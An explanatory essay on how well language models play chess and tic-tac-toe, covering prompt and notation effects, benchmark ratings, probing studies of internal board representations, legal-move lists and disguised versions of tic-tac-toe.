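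In November 2024 Dynomight compared 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well, and Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that it gave the weakened Stockfish "a run for its money". Rauno, in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, listed the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

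- Large models learn chess in their first stage of training, and further training to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained this one model on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess.

The first experiment could not show which of them was right. One of Rauno's readers noticed that Dynomight had prompted the completion models with instructions, although these models do best when given a text to continue.

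Dynomight's second experiment is more useful because it changed the prompt and kept the model the same. It brought GPT-4o's play close to that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o is a chat model, so chat training had made its chess ability harder to bring out with a plain question but had not destroyed it.

Retraining provides similar evidence. A reader told Dynomight about an OpenAI employee who had trained a GPT-3.5 chat model further on chess. As Dynomight understood the results, 100 examples were enough to bring it up to the level of the instruct model. A hundred examples can't teach a program chess from nothing, so most of the ability must have been there already. But the prompt can still matter after more training. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that GPT-3.5 played at dramatically different levels with two ways of presenting the game, even after training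 on each.

Training data probably accounts for much of the difference between companies. In November 2024, Willison noted that only OpenAI's models had shown a talent for chess, and attributed this to OpenAI's collection of games. The data may therefore explain why OpenAI's models could play at all, while the prompt may explain why some of them seemed unable to.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

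Newer chat models had begun to improve at chess before anyone found a good prompt for them. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave each model the same 1,000 puzzles, with the position written as a short code. GPT-4 solved 19.5% and gave illegal moves 18.3% of the time. GPT-4o solved 50.1% and gave illegal moves 12.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2%, and nearly half its answers were illegal moves.

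Training models to reason before answering made a bigger difference. *LLM Chess* (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Many failed to finish their games or win consistently, but the reasoning models did clearly better than the rest. Beating random moves takes hardly any chess skill, so this part of the test mostly measures whether a model can keep giving legal moves in the required form. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, the test's creator, Saplin, added games against a rated engine and wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player.

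The best-known contest took place in August 2025 on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists. Eight models played a three-day knockout, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok in the final, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. According to Chessdom, the models received the game as text and had no tools or program to check their moves.

A chess columnist in The Spectator called the play "woeful", but noted that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. In the 2023 experiments of Kuo and colleagues, fewer than 2% of games ended normally. The difference is very large, but it can't be used to measure the improvement because the opponents and the rules for retries were different.

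Two months before the contest, Acher had got the same model, o3, to attempt illegal moves after as few as four moves. The two results are compatible because a model can win a tournament against other language models without playing reliably. A knockout also ranks players poorly, since one bad match eliminates a good player. Google had said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that its final ranking would instead come from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The organizers later put the number at more than 40 matches per pair.

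Results were less impressive when researchers chose a human-like opponent. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

Some answers that testers count as illegal moves are failures to write the move properly. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer as illegal if a program cannot read a move in it. That happened in 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers but less than 1% of GPT-5's. Unreadable answers matter to people who want to use the model, but they don't show whether it can track where the pieces are.

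### Two ratings for the same model

Benjamin Brumfield, a machine-learning engineer, runs ChessBench, a site that compares language models at chess. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) summarizes the site's results. Claude wrote the summary, so its figures are second-hand and need some care.

By that account, *ChessBench* (2026) rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, at 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119. It also gave each model a coherence score, the share of its moves that were legal multiplied by the share of its games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915. Both of its shares must be at least that high, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move.

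The summary wrongly applies that 8.5% to the highest-rated model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so up to 19% of its games may have contained an illegal move. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so its upper limit is about 24%. People who know the rules hardly ever make illegal moves. On these figures, Marcus and Davis's complaint about reliability still held for leading models in mid-2026, though these models broke the rules much less often than GPT-3.5 had in conversation.

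Three months later, another test gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a far higher rating. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had models play 32 games against each of eight chess engines and estimated the models' ratings on the scale Lichess uses for fast games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale.

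Bhaskar and colleagues mainly presented their own system, QUEEN, which reached 2697. It joins a small language model to a chess network that already plays at a nearly superhuman level, and the language model learns to interpret the network's internal representation of the position. This is a promising way to get good explanations of chess moves, but it can't show what a language model learns about chess from text.

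The two ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro are 1,052 points apart. If they were on the same scale, the higher-rated version would score more than 99% against the lower-rated one. Part of the gap must come from differences between the scales. Acher noted in 2023 that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation, and the *LLM Chess* leaderboard carries a warning against comparing ratings from different pools.

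Illegal moves could account for much of the rest. A model that forfeits 19% of its games can't score more than 81%, even if it wins all the others, so its rating would be at most about 250 points above the average of its opponents. If ChessBench used weak opponents and counted every illegal move as a loss, a strong player that occasionally made illegal moves would get a low rating. The prompts and the time allowed for reasoning may also have mattered.

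This would not be hard to test. Someone could run Gemini 3.1 Pro with both prompts against the same engine at the same setting, and publish two ratings for each prompt: one that counts an illegal move as a loss, and one that lets the model try again.

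## Why the way a position is written changes the result

The testers who got good chess out of GPT-3.5 sent it the moves of the game, so it had to work out where the pieces stood. When people showed it the board in 2023, it played worse, even though it seems easier to play when you can see the board.

### One position in two notations

Suppose that each player has advanced the king's pawn two squares and brought out a knight. The two standard notations record this as follows:

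- PGN: `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`
- FEN: `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3`

PGN lists the changes to the board, move by move. "Nf3" means that a white knight went to f3, but it doesn't give the knight's starting square or the position of any other piece. To find the current position, a reader has to start from the initial setup and play through the moves in order. One reader of the chess case study pointed out a shortcut: a piece usually stands on the square named in its latest move. This works less well later in the game, when many pieces have moved several times and others have left the board.

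FEN describes the board directly. The long first part lists the eight rows from Black's side to White's, with a slash between rows. Capital letters are white pieces, small letters are black pieces, and digits count empty squares, so "2n5" means two empty squares, a black knight and five empty squares. The rest shows that it is White's turn, that both players may still castle on either side, that no en passant capture is available, that two turns have passed without a capture or pawn move, and that move 3 comes next.

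Suppose White wants to move the bishop from f1 to b5, which requires e2, d3 and c4 to be empty. The PGN shows that the pawn has left e2 and that no piece has moved to d3 or c4. In the FEN, a reader has to count along three rows to find these squares. For example, the row containing d3 is written "5N2", which means its first five squares are empty, and d3 is the fourth. This counting takes some effort, but it gets no harder as the game goes on.

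According to Junkin and Nathanson's *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a model that plays from PGN has more work to do than one that plays from FEN, because it has to work out the board from the moves before it can choose its own. But FEN leaves out the game's history, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes, so a player who sees only the FEN can't tell whether a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

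FEN is also difficult for language models because they read tokens, not letters. Junkin and Nathanson found that the standard tokenizers for two models joined "pk", a pawn next to a king, into a single token. Neither model learned to play until the researchers made every character a separate token and replaced the digits with a dot for each empty square. But awkward tokens don't always matter. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compared ordinary FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a board drawn in plain text, and the model Qwen2.5 initially scored about the same with all three.

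### The trials with FEN and Unicode boards

Several readers of the chess case study suggested using FEN to prevent illegal moves, but someone had already tried it. GPT-3.5 struggled from the start to keep the FEN correct. It made its first illegal move on move 7 and many more from about move 13. In the case study's four games, which used the plain game record, it made no illegal moves before move 20. It also did badly with a board made of Unicode chess symbols.

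One game is weak evidence, and the FEN trial may have been unfair. GPT-3.5 apparently had to update the FEN itself, so any mistake it made would have stayed in the text and misled it on later moves. A better test would give it a correct FEN before every turn.

The person who reported the trial thought that GPT-3.5 had seen too few FENs in training. *ChessQA* (2025), however, describes FEN and PGN as "ubiquitous in online databases, engines, and forums". FEN could be common online and still be much rarer than game records, but only OpenAI could count how often each appeared in its data.

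People drew two different conclusions from such failures. One reader complained that he or she would have called GPT AGI if it hadn't seemed to need to learn each thing separately. A person who can play chess can learn FEN in a few minutes and then play from it. If GPT-3.5 can play only from game records, its skill is narrower than the ability to play chess. The other possibility is that GPT-3.5 does know how the pieces move but reads FEN badly, like a good player given the position in a foreign language.

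*ChessArena* provides some evidence that misreading isn't the only reason models play badly from FEN. In its tests, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model called Doubao identified the pieces in a FEN accurately, but their play was much weaker than their reading. This result doesn't show whether they would have played better from a list of moves.

Familiarity also matters. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared two ways of writing chess moves. The usual notation writes a knight's move as Nf3, while the notation that chess programs use writes it as g1f3, which is easier to interpret because it names both squares. Two small models still did better with the usual notation, and the paper suggests that they had seen far more of it in training.

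With enough training, a model can play very well from FEN. Junkin and Nathanson trained one small model on FEN and another of the same size on PGN. Both almost always made legal moves, but the FEN model found the best move over 60% of the time and the PGN model only 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the training examples came from different collections, and only the FEN model had access to the whole text at once. Still, GPT-3.5's trouble with FEN can't be due to the notation alone.

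By 2025 FEN even helped one commercial model. The tests in *LLM Chess* normally show the board in Unicode symbols. Against an opponent that moved at random, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% with the Unicode board, 88% with a plain-text drawing and 95% with FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored between 62% and 63% with all three formats. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so the gap between 88% and 95% could easily be luck, but the gap between 73% and 95% probably isn't. A format that hurts one model may therefore make no difference to another.

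*Beyond Accuracy* changed the position itself by turning the board 90 degrees. Without pawns, this doesn't change how good the position is for either side, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. Yet ChatGPT's assessment changed by about 25 pawns, or nearly three queens, according to *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a Lichess post that reviews the study. This looks like a failure to understand chess, though difficulty reading the position could be part of the problem. FEN keeps the squares of a row together but spreads those of a column across eight rows, so turning the board also changes which lines are easy to read.

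The same Lichess post describes an experiment with up to ten pieces on each side, placed at random. Without reasoning, ChatGPT found a legal move only about a quarter of the time. With moderate reasoning, it almost always found one. So it knew how the pieces move, but it needed to reason to apply that knowledge reliably to a strange position. It was much less able to choose good moves. Even with moderate reasoning, its moves lost the equivalent of three pawns on average.

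### How conversation can hide a skill

Presenting a position in a conversation can also change the result. When the text so far looks like the record of a strong game, a model trained on many such records gives a high probability to a strong next move. In a chat, the text also contains a request and markers that show who is speaking, and few of the examples in the model's chat training probably contained good chess. The model may still be able to work out where the pieces are, but it may not do so in a chat.

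Repeating the earlier moves was one of the changes that had improved GPT-4o's chess. Willison explained that it helped the model reconstruct the state of the board. There may also be a simpler reason: repetition puts a game record just before GPT-4o's own move, so the model can continue the record as a completion model would. A tester could compare these explanations by having the model repeat the moves in ordinary English sentences, which would contain the same information but not look like a game record.

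### Format changes in other tests

Even much smaller changes can affect a model's score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 53 tasks, changing only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after labels like "Passage" and "Answer". On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two formats that meant the same thing. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by as much as 56 points between formats, but by 6.4 points or less on half the tasks.

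In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 different ones on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. By choosing the right character, they could put any of the models they compared in first place. Later reviews and experiments found similar problems. For example, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes how rewording the instructions can also change the ranking of models.

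| Source | What changed | Model | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Spacing, capitals and punctuation | GPT-3.5 | Median gap of 6.4 points, largest gap of 56 |
| Su and colleagues | One character between examples | Three small open models | Gaps of 18 to 29 points on MMLU |
| Su and colleagues | One character between examples | GPT-4o | 33% to 79% on MMLU |
| *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* | The prompt | Llama-2-70B-chat | 9% to 55% |
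| *LLM Chess* | The drawing of the board | o4-mini | 73% to 95% |

These ranges compare the best format with the worst, so they exaggerate what most users would notice. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters but scored only 33% with a question mark between the examples, and guessing would get 25%. A question mark can't have removed GPT-4o's knowledge of law or history, so the format must have blocked an ability that the model had.

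Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. On a test of common sense, Su and colleagues found a gap of 40 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 29 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising one small Qwen model's MMLU score by 14 points.

Models lose some points because the scoring program cannot read their answers, which has nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyzed 140,000 answers from four models and found that unreadable answers caused much of the difference in accuracy. Chess tests that count an unreadable answer as an illegal move have the same problem.

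### Looking for the board inside a model

Prompts can only show how a model behaves. To find out whether it represents the board internally, researchers have to look at the numbers inside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to read one fact from those numbers, such as which piece is on e4. They then test the probe on games that were not used to train it.

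A probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the board from the moves itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers also try the probe on an untrained network. The probe will get many squares right even there, since most squares are empty and some pieces rarely move, so only the improvement over that score counts as evidence.

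In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed chess for this kind of research because the exact position is known after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello, which has simpler rules but still far too many possible games to memorize. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opposing discs they enclose. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are but not what color they are now.

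Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves. Their probe could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the model made moves that were legal on that board.

Earlier researchers had needed a more complex probe than a linear one to read the board from the Othello model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had been recording discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white. Marcus made this model the one exception to his claim that language models never form proper world models.

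Chess provides a second exception. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two small models trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models received the games in PGN, a text notation for chess moves, one character at a time, with no rules and no picture of a board. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn each one differed from every game in the training data.

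Karvonen's first report, in January 2024, said the linear probes were 99.2% accurate per square. The later paper gives 99.1% for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.2% accuracy would get all 64 squares of a board right only about 60% of the time (0.992 to the power of 64). For the later figures, the chance would be 56% and 77%.

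The errors are probably not independent. A probe that misses a knight's move will get two squares wrong, the one the knight left and the one it reached. If all errors came in pairs like this, the average of 99.2% would mean that about 77% of boards were completely correct. An error can also come from the probe rather than the model. And predicting moves may not require tracking every square. One reader of the chess case study argued that training a model to predict moves wouldn't lead it to keep details that don't help with prediction.

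A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not be using it. Karvonen tested this by deleting a piece the model was about to move from its internal board, while leaving the written game record unchanged. The larger model then made moves that were legal without the piece 92% of the time. When Karvonen left the internal board alone, only about 41% of its moves were legal without the piece, mostly because it tried to move that piece. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone that the model uses its internal board, because changing the board changed its moves.

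The same experiments help explain why strange openings hurt some models. In Carlini's puzzles, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did half as well when absurd moves had led to the position, either because it had lost track of the board or because it was predicting the moves of bad players. Karvonen found that the chess model also estimated how strong the players were. After 20 random moves, a probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of games, and the larger model won only 17% of its games against a weak version of Stockfish. When Karvonen adjusted the model's internal numbers toward those typical of strong players, it won 43%.

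So the model could play better than it did, but the opening had led it to imitate weak players. This is direct evidence that the text before a question can suppress a skill, but it comes from a small chess model and doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Carlini's puzzles.

### Legal moves without a coherent board

Legal moves are weaker evidence than they seem that a model is tracking the board accurately. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will still make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

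Researchers have proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognize continuations that are legal in only one of them. The first test applies to 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5, which reach the same position and leave White with the same legal moves. The game records look different, so a model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which text might treat them differently.

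Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model, trained on the shortest routes between pairs of places, found the shortest route on 97% of new trips, and a probe identified the taxi's location 91% of the time. But the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the test with two routes to the same place. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with other legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, it completed just 8% of its trips with valid directions. The map they reconstructed from another model's directions contained impossible streets that crossed over one another.

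These models had learned something about Manhattan, but not a map they could rely on after a wrong turn. Better training data made a large difference. A model trained on random routes still completed every trip when 10% of its turns were detours. In Othello, the model trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games may learn more about which moves they usually make than about which moves the rules allow.

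GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in puzzles about where three people are sitting. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed every seat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true, and it scored only 0.21 on that test. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a comparable result in physics, where a model predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's laws.

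Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tested them against an opponent that, on each turn, looked for the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. The best made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games, but all 24 eventually made illegal moves against this opponent.

One of the most robust models, like Karvonen's, had learned from 16 million Lichess games. An opponent that could see the model's probabilities forced it into an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games where each side had first made 30 random moves. Access to the probabilities made this a much harsher test than normal play, but a model that had fully learned the rules would have passed it.

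Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board their probes found had little influence on the models' moves in most cases, which seems to contradict Karvonen. However, they used only the last layer. In Karvonen's smaller model, 85.5% of the moves were legal on the altered board after an edit to a single middle layer, compared with 42.5% after an edit to only the last layer, which was barely more than with no edit. The model may use its board in the middle layers to choose a move and no longer need it by the last layer.

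### What this means for Marcus's claim

If Marcus means that a language model can't form any model of a chessboard from text, Karvonen's experiment shows that he is wrong. The network formed a record of the pieces and used it to choose its moves, though nobody had built a board into it or told it the rules. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT has such a record too. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders examine the numbers inside its models, so the evidence for a board inside GPT-3.5 comes only from how it plays.

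Marcus can still argue that such a record is not a proper world model unless it works in every position. By that standard, all 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's models failed. Even Karvonen's larger model, which made legal moves 99.8% of the time, would break the rules in about 8% of games if it had to make 40 moves in each and its errors were independent. But these results show that a model's record of the board can be unreliable, especially in unfamiliar positions, not that the model has no such record. They therefore support a narrower claim than the one Marcus made in 2025.

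An illegal move doesn't show that the model's internal board was wrong. Balogh and Jelasity tested a model trained on Lichess games against an opponent designed to make the probe misread the position. The model made some illegal moves, and about four-fifths of them were also illegal on the board that the probe found. The model therefore contained the information needed to reject most of these moves, which fits the explanation that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt gave in the paper that Marcus cited.

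## When the prompt does part of the work: legal-move lists and tic-tac-toe

On 27 May 2023, a Twitter user called kenshin9000 announced in a thread tagging Gary Marcus that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both follow a chess game indefinitely if given the information in the right way. The thread's prompts gave the model the current position and a list of the legal moves. GPT-3.5 received neither in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*.

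### The "logic core" thread

The thread consisted of screenshots and links to conversations in which a model chose a move in a single position. Some positions came late in a game, at moves 73, 121 and 149. In one conversation, kenshin9000 had GPT-3.5 answer the same question 17 more times, and reported that every move was legal and decent. In other conversations the models made mistakes about the board. Pointing out the illegal move and repeating the position usually corrected them in fewer than three attempts.

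kenshin9000 also claimed that the models occasionally drew against Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program, which had half a second to think about each move. For these games, an extra program, written by GPT-4, supplied more detailed descriptions of the position than the ones in the screenshots.

From this, kenshin9000 concluded that language models have a "logic core" that works only when it receives information in certain exact forms. There are far more possible chess games than recorded ones, so the late positions were almost certainly not in the training data. To kenshin9000, this meant the models must have been reasoning about something new.

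kenshin9000 promised to publish the code and some drawn games in about a week, then asked for another week. Demonstrations with Go and with altered chess rules were to follow. The surviving copy of the thread contains none of these, and no reply from Marcus. Without the games or the number of attempts, nobody can check the claim about draws.

### What a list of legal moves gives away

A program with no chess knowledge can always play legally, at move 5 or at move 149, by picking at random from a list of legal moves. So the 17 legal answers show that GPT-3.5 could copy an item from a list, which is much less than following a game. Late positions were also no harder to follow than early ones, because the prompt gave the position of every piece.

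The draws would be better evidence. A player choosing moves at random would lose almost every game against Stockfish 8, even if Stockfish had only half a second per move. But we would need to know how many games the models played, and how often a random player drew under the same conditions. If the random player drew none of 1,000 games, its true draw rate would very probably be below 0.3%. A model that drew 2% of a few hundred games would then clearly be doing better than guessing.

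Later researchers did include random players. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* used one as the bottom of its scale, and *ChessArena* rated one alongside the language models. *ChessArena* also tested several models with and without a list of legal moves.

| Player | Rating with the list | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1819 | 1616 |
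| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 | 1743 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1623 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1482 |
| Random player | 1524 | Not tested |

All four models did better with the list, by 63 to 203 points, although the margins of error are so wide that any one of these differences could be due to chance. Without the list, DeepSeek-V3 was rated below a player that chose legal moves at random. Models that ranked below the random player mostly lost by forfeit for giving illegal or unreadable moves. A list can therefore raise a model's rating a lot without improving its judgment of which moves are good.

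Being able to request a list of legal moves doesn't help every model. In *LLM Chess*, models could normally request the list before choosing a move. When the researchers removed that option, Grok 3 Mini's score against a random opponent fell from 62% to 37%, but o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%. When the list was already in the prompt, o4-mini scored 93%, so it probably had trouble with making the requests rather than with the list itself. The smaller of these differences may be luck.

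A draw in these tests can be weak evidence of chess skill. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games against the random opponent and won one of 30. Games were stopped after 100 moves by each side, and nearly all of GPT-4o's lasted about that long. It could keep choosing legal moves but hardly ever reached checkmate, even against random play.

### New positions and familiar patterns

kenshin9000 was right that the models can't have memorized every position they faced. But a player can handle a new position without analyzing it as a whole. Suppose a program follows three rules: capture the most valuable piece you can, otherwise give check, and otherwise move a pawn forward. It can choose a move in positions that have never occurred before, and many of its moves will look decent. A language model may have learned thousands of patterns like these from games and commentary.

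One person replying to the thread made a similar point. This person wrote that few people who had used GPT-4 doubted it could handle new information, and that the important question was how it would do with slightly different pieces on a board of another size. kenshin9000 answered that it could play such games too, and promised an example.

kenshin9000 also mentioned that a model sometimes described the board wrongly but still chose a decent move. If the model had worked out its move from that description, a wrong description should often have led to a bad move. So the move probably came from somewhere else. It could have come from familiar patterns, or from an accurate internal record that the model failed to put into words. Either way, its written explanation is poor evidence of how it chose.

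Long descriptions of the board did not save GPT-4 from heavy defeats in the first tests by Slatton. His prompts were different, so this doesn't refute the claim about Stockfish 8, but it makes a full record of the drawn games more important. Several controls would have made the claim much stronger:

- Remove the list of legal moves and leave the rest of the prompt alone, to see how often the model finds a legal move itself.
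- Mix illegal moves into the list. A model that understands the position should avoid them.
- Keep the list but replace the board with a different one. If the model's moves are just as good, it isn't using the board.
- Have a random player and a simple program, such as the one with three rules, choose from the same lists against the same version of Stockfish.
- Give the same information in several formats. The claim that the logic core needs an exact form requires the other formats to fail.
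- Publish every game and count every retry.

### Tic-tac-toe in 2023 and 2024

When people asked to see the method tried on tic-tac-toe, kenshin9000 posted one conversation as an example of optimal play, but admitted that the method was not yet stable. Tic-tac-toe is a good test because a computer can work through every possible continuation, so a researcher can identify every mistake a model makes, which nobody can do for chess. The usual program, minimax, assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. If both players make no mistakes, the game is always a draw.

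In *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, Liga and Pasetto (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 play four games each against minimax, which always moved first. The models lost 11 of the 12 games, and Claude 2 drew the other, despite plenty of help. The prompt numbered the squares from 1 to 9 and listed all eight winning lines, and the models had to write down after every move which lines were still open to each player.

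The models often listed open lines incorrectly. In three of GPT-4's four games, fewer than half of the lines it listed as open to itself were actually open. Liga and Pasetto had expected models that kept better lists to survive longer, but found no such connection. With so few games, only a strong connection would have shown up. The researchers also taunted the models and threatened to erase them. The single draw came after a milder request to make the best possible move.

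*Show, Don't Tell* (Hora de Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against a much weaker opponent that moved at random. The models went first and saw the rules and the current board every turn, but not a list of the empty squares. A model lost if it chose an occupied square. At the lowest temperature, where a model's choices are least random, GPT-3.5 won 53% of its games and GPT-4 won 71%. At the highest temperature, they won 19% and 50%.

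When both players choose empty squares at random, the first player wins about 58% of games because that player gets the extra move. So GPT-3.5 did worse than random play at every temperature, while GPT-4 did better at all but the highest. Minimax won 996 of 1,000 games against the same opponent and drew the other four.

GPT-3.5 seemed to lose many games by choosing squares in the middle row that were already taken. A list of empty squares would have prevented those losses and made GPT-3.5 look like a better player without improving its strategy. Both models also missed many winning moves and failed to block many of their opponent's, and a list of empty squares would not have identified those moves.

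Comparing a model with a random player is misleading unless both follow the same rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024), the random player won least often and was disqualified more often than the language models, so it evidently did not choose only from empty squares. It was therefore easier to beat than the random player of Hora de Carvalho and colleagues. When the models received the board as an image, none of the 210 games ended in a draw, although two competent players should always draw.

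Somani (2024) tested whether the models were misreading the board. GPT-4o correctly judged whether someone had won on 92 of 100 random boards, and Claude Opus on 53. Somani still won every game against both. GPT-4o's problem was therefore mostly in choosing moves. But the test was incomplete because none of the boards were draws, and recognizing a finished line is easier than seeing that the opponent is about to finish one. In a game described in *Who is a Better Player* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an immediate win and then lost to GPT-4o.

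### Newer models and the rotated board

Reasoning models are far better at tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine models each play 100 games against a perfect opponent, going first in half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and lost four, and the open model GLM-5.2 drew 91. The two weakest were smaller models, GPT-5 nano with 76 draws and GPT-OSS with 80.

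The comparison with 2023 is not exact, because Rada and Lisý's program described the available moves to the models. Even so, GPT-OSS failed to give a usable move in eight games against a perfect opponent. It failed in 23 against a weaker opponent, which estimated the value of its moves by playing out random games. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's occasional mistakes led to positions GPT-OSS had rarely seen in training. If so, GPT-OSS was relying partly on familiar positions, and it looked better against the perfect opponent because that opponent's moves kept the game within them.

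GPT-5 mini also played better with more reasoning. In positions where a mistake was possible, it made the best available move 76% of the time with reasoning set to low and 92% with it set to high. It wrote about five times as much text per move at the high setting.

The progress doesn't extend to every simple game. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to line up four, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random player, then lost all ten against the program that plays out random games. They lasted only about ten moves on average in those losses, although the player who goes second can hold out for 20 against perfect play. A model can easily beat a random player while planning badly.

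The best-known recent failure at tic-tac-toe came in a conversation about the game rather than while playing it. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Gary Smith, an economics professor at Pomona College, told the model about "rotated tic-tac-toe", in which the players turn the empty board 90 degrees before they start. The rotation changes nothing, because an empty board looks the same after a quarter turn.

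According to Futurism, GPT-5 correctly explained that rotation turns every winning line into another winning line and leaves the strategy the same. But it claimed that people might find the rotated game harder because they are used to scanning an upright board. It offered to draw labeled boards to show why, then produced garbled pictures with misspelled labels and meaningless blank grids.

GPT-5 had just stated all the facts it needed to recognize that the rotation was a joke, but it failed to apply them and invented a difference for human players. The pictures are weaker evidence of a failure to understand the game, because drawing labels accurately is a separate skill. Some other models at the time recognized the joke game for what it was. When another user described the "new game" to Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answered that it was ordinary tic-tac-toe.

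### The same game with numbers

A much larger change can also leave tic-tac-toe the same. Two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and neither can take a number that is already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This seems to be a game about arithmetic until somebody writes the numbers in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

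Every row, column and diagonal of the magic square adds up to 15. There are exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, and they are the square's eight lines. Taking a number is therefore the same as marking its cell in tic-tac-toe, and three numbers that add up to 15 complete a line.

Suppose Ann takes 5 and Ben takes 7. Ann then takes 2 and needs 8 to make 15, so Ben takes 8. Then Ann takes 4. She can win with 9, because 2 + 4 + 9 = 15, or with 6, because 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Ben can take only one of them, so Ann wins.

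On the board, Ann started in the center and Ben replied in the middle of the top row, which was a mistake. Ann took the top left corner, Ben blocked the diagonal, and Ann took the bottom left corner. She then needed one more square to complete either the left column or the other diagonal. Most people who play tic-tac-toe would notice this threat on the board but would have to calculate to find it in the numbers.

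Rada and Lisý tested their nine models on the number game and two more disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, they added 5 to every number, making the winning total 30. In the other, players had to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps and could use each jump length only once. The table shows how often six of the models chose the best available move.
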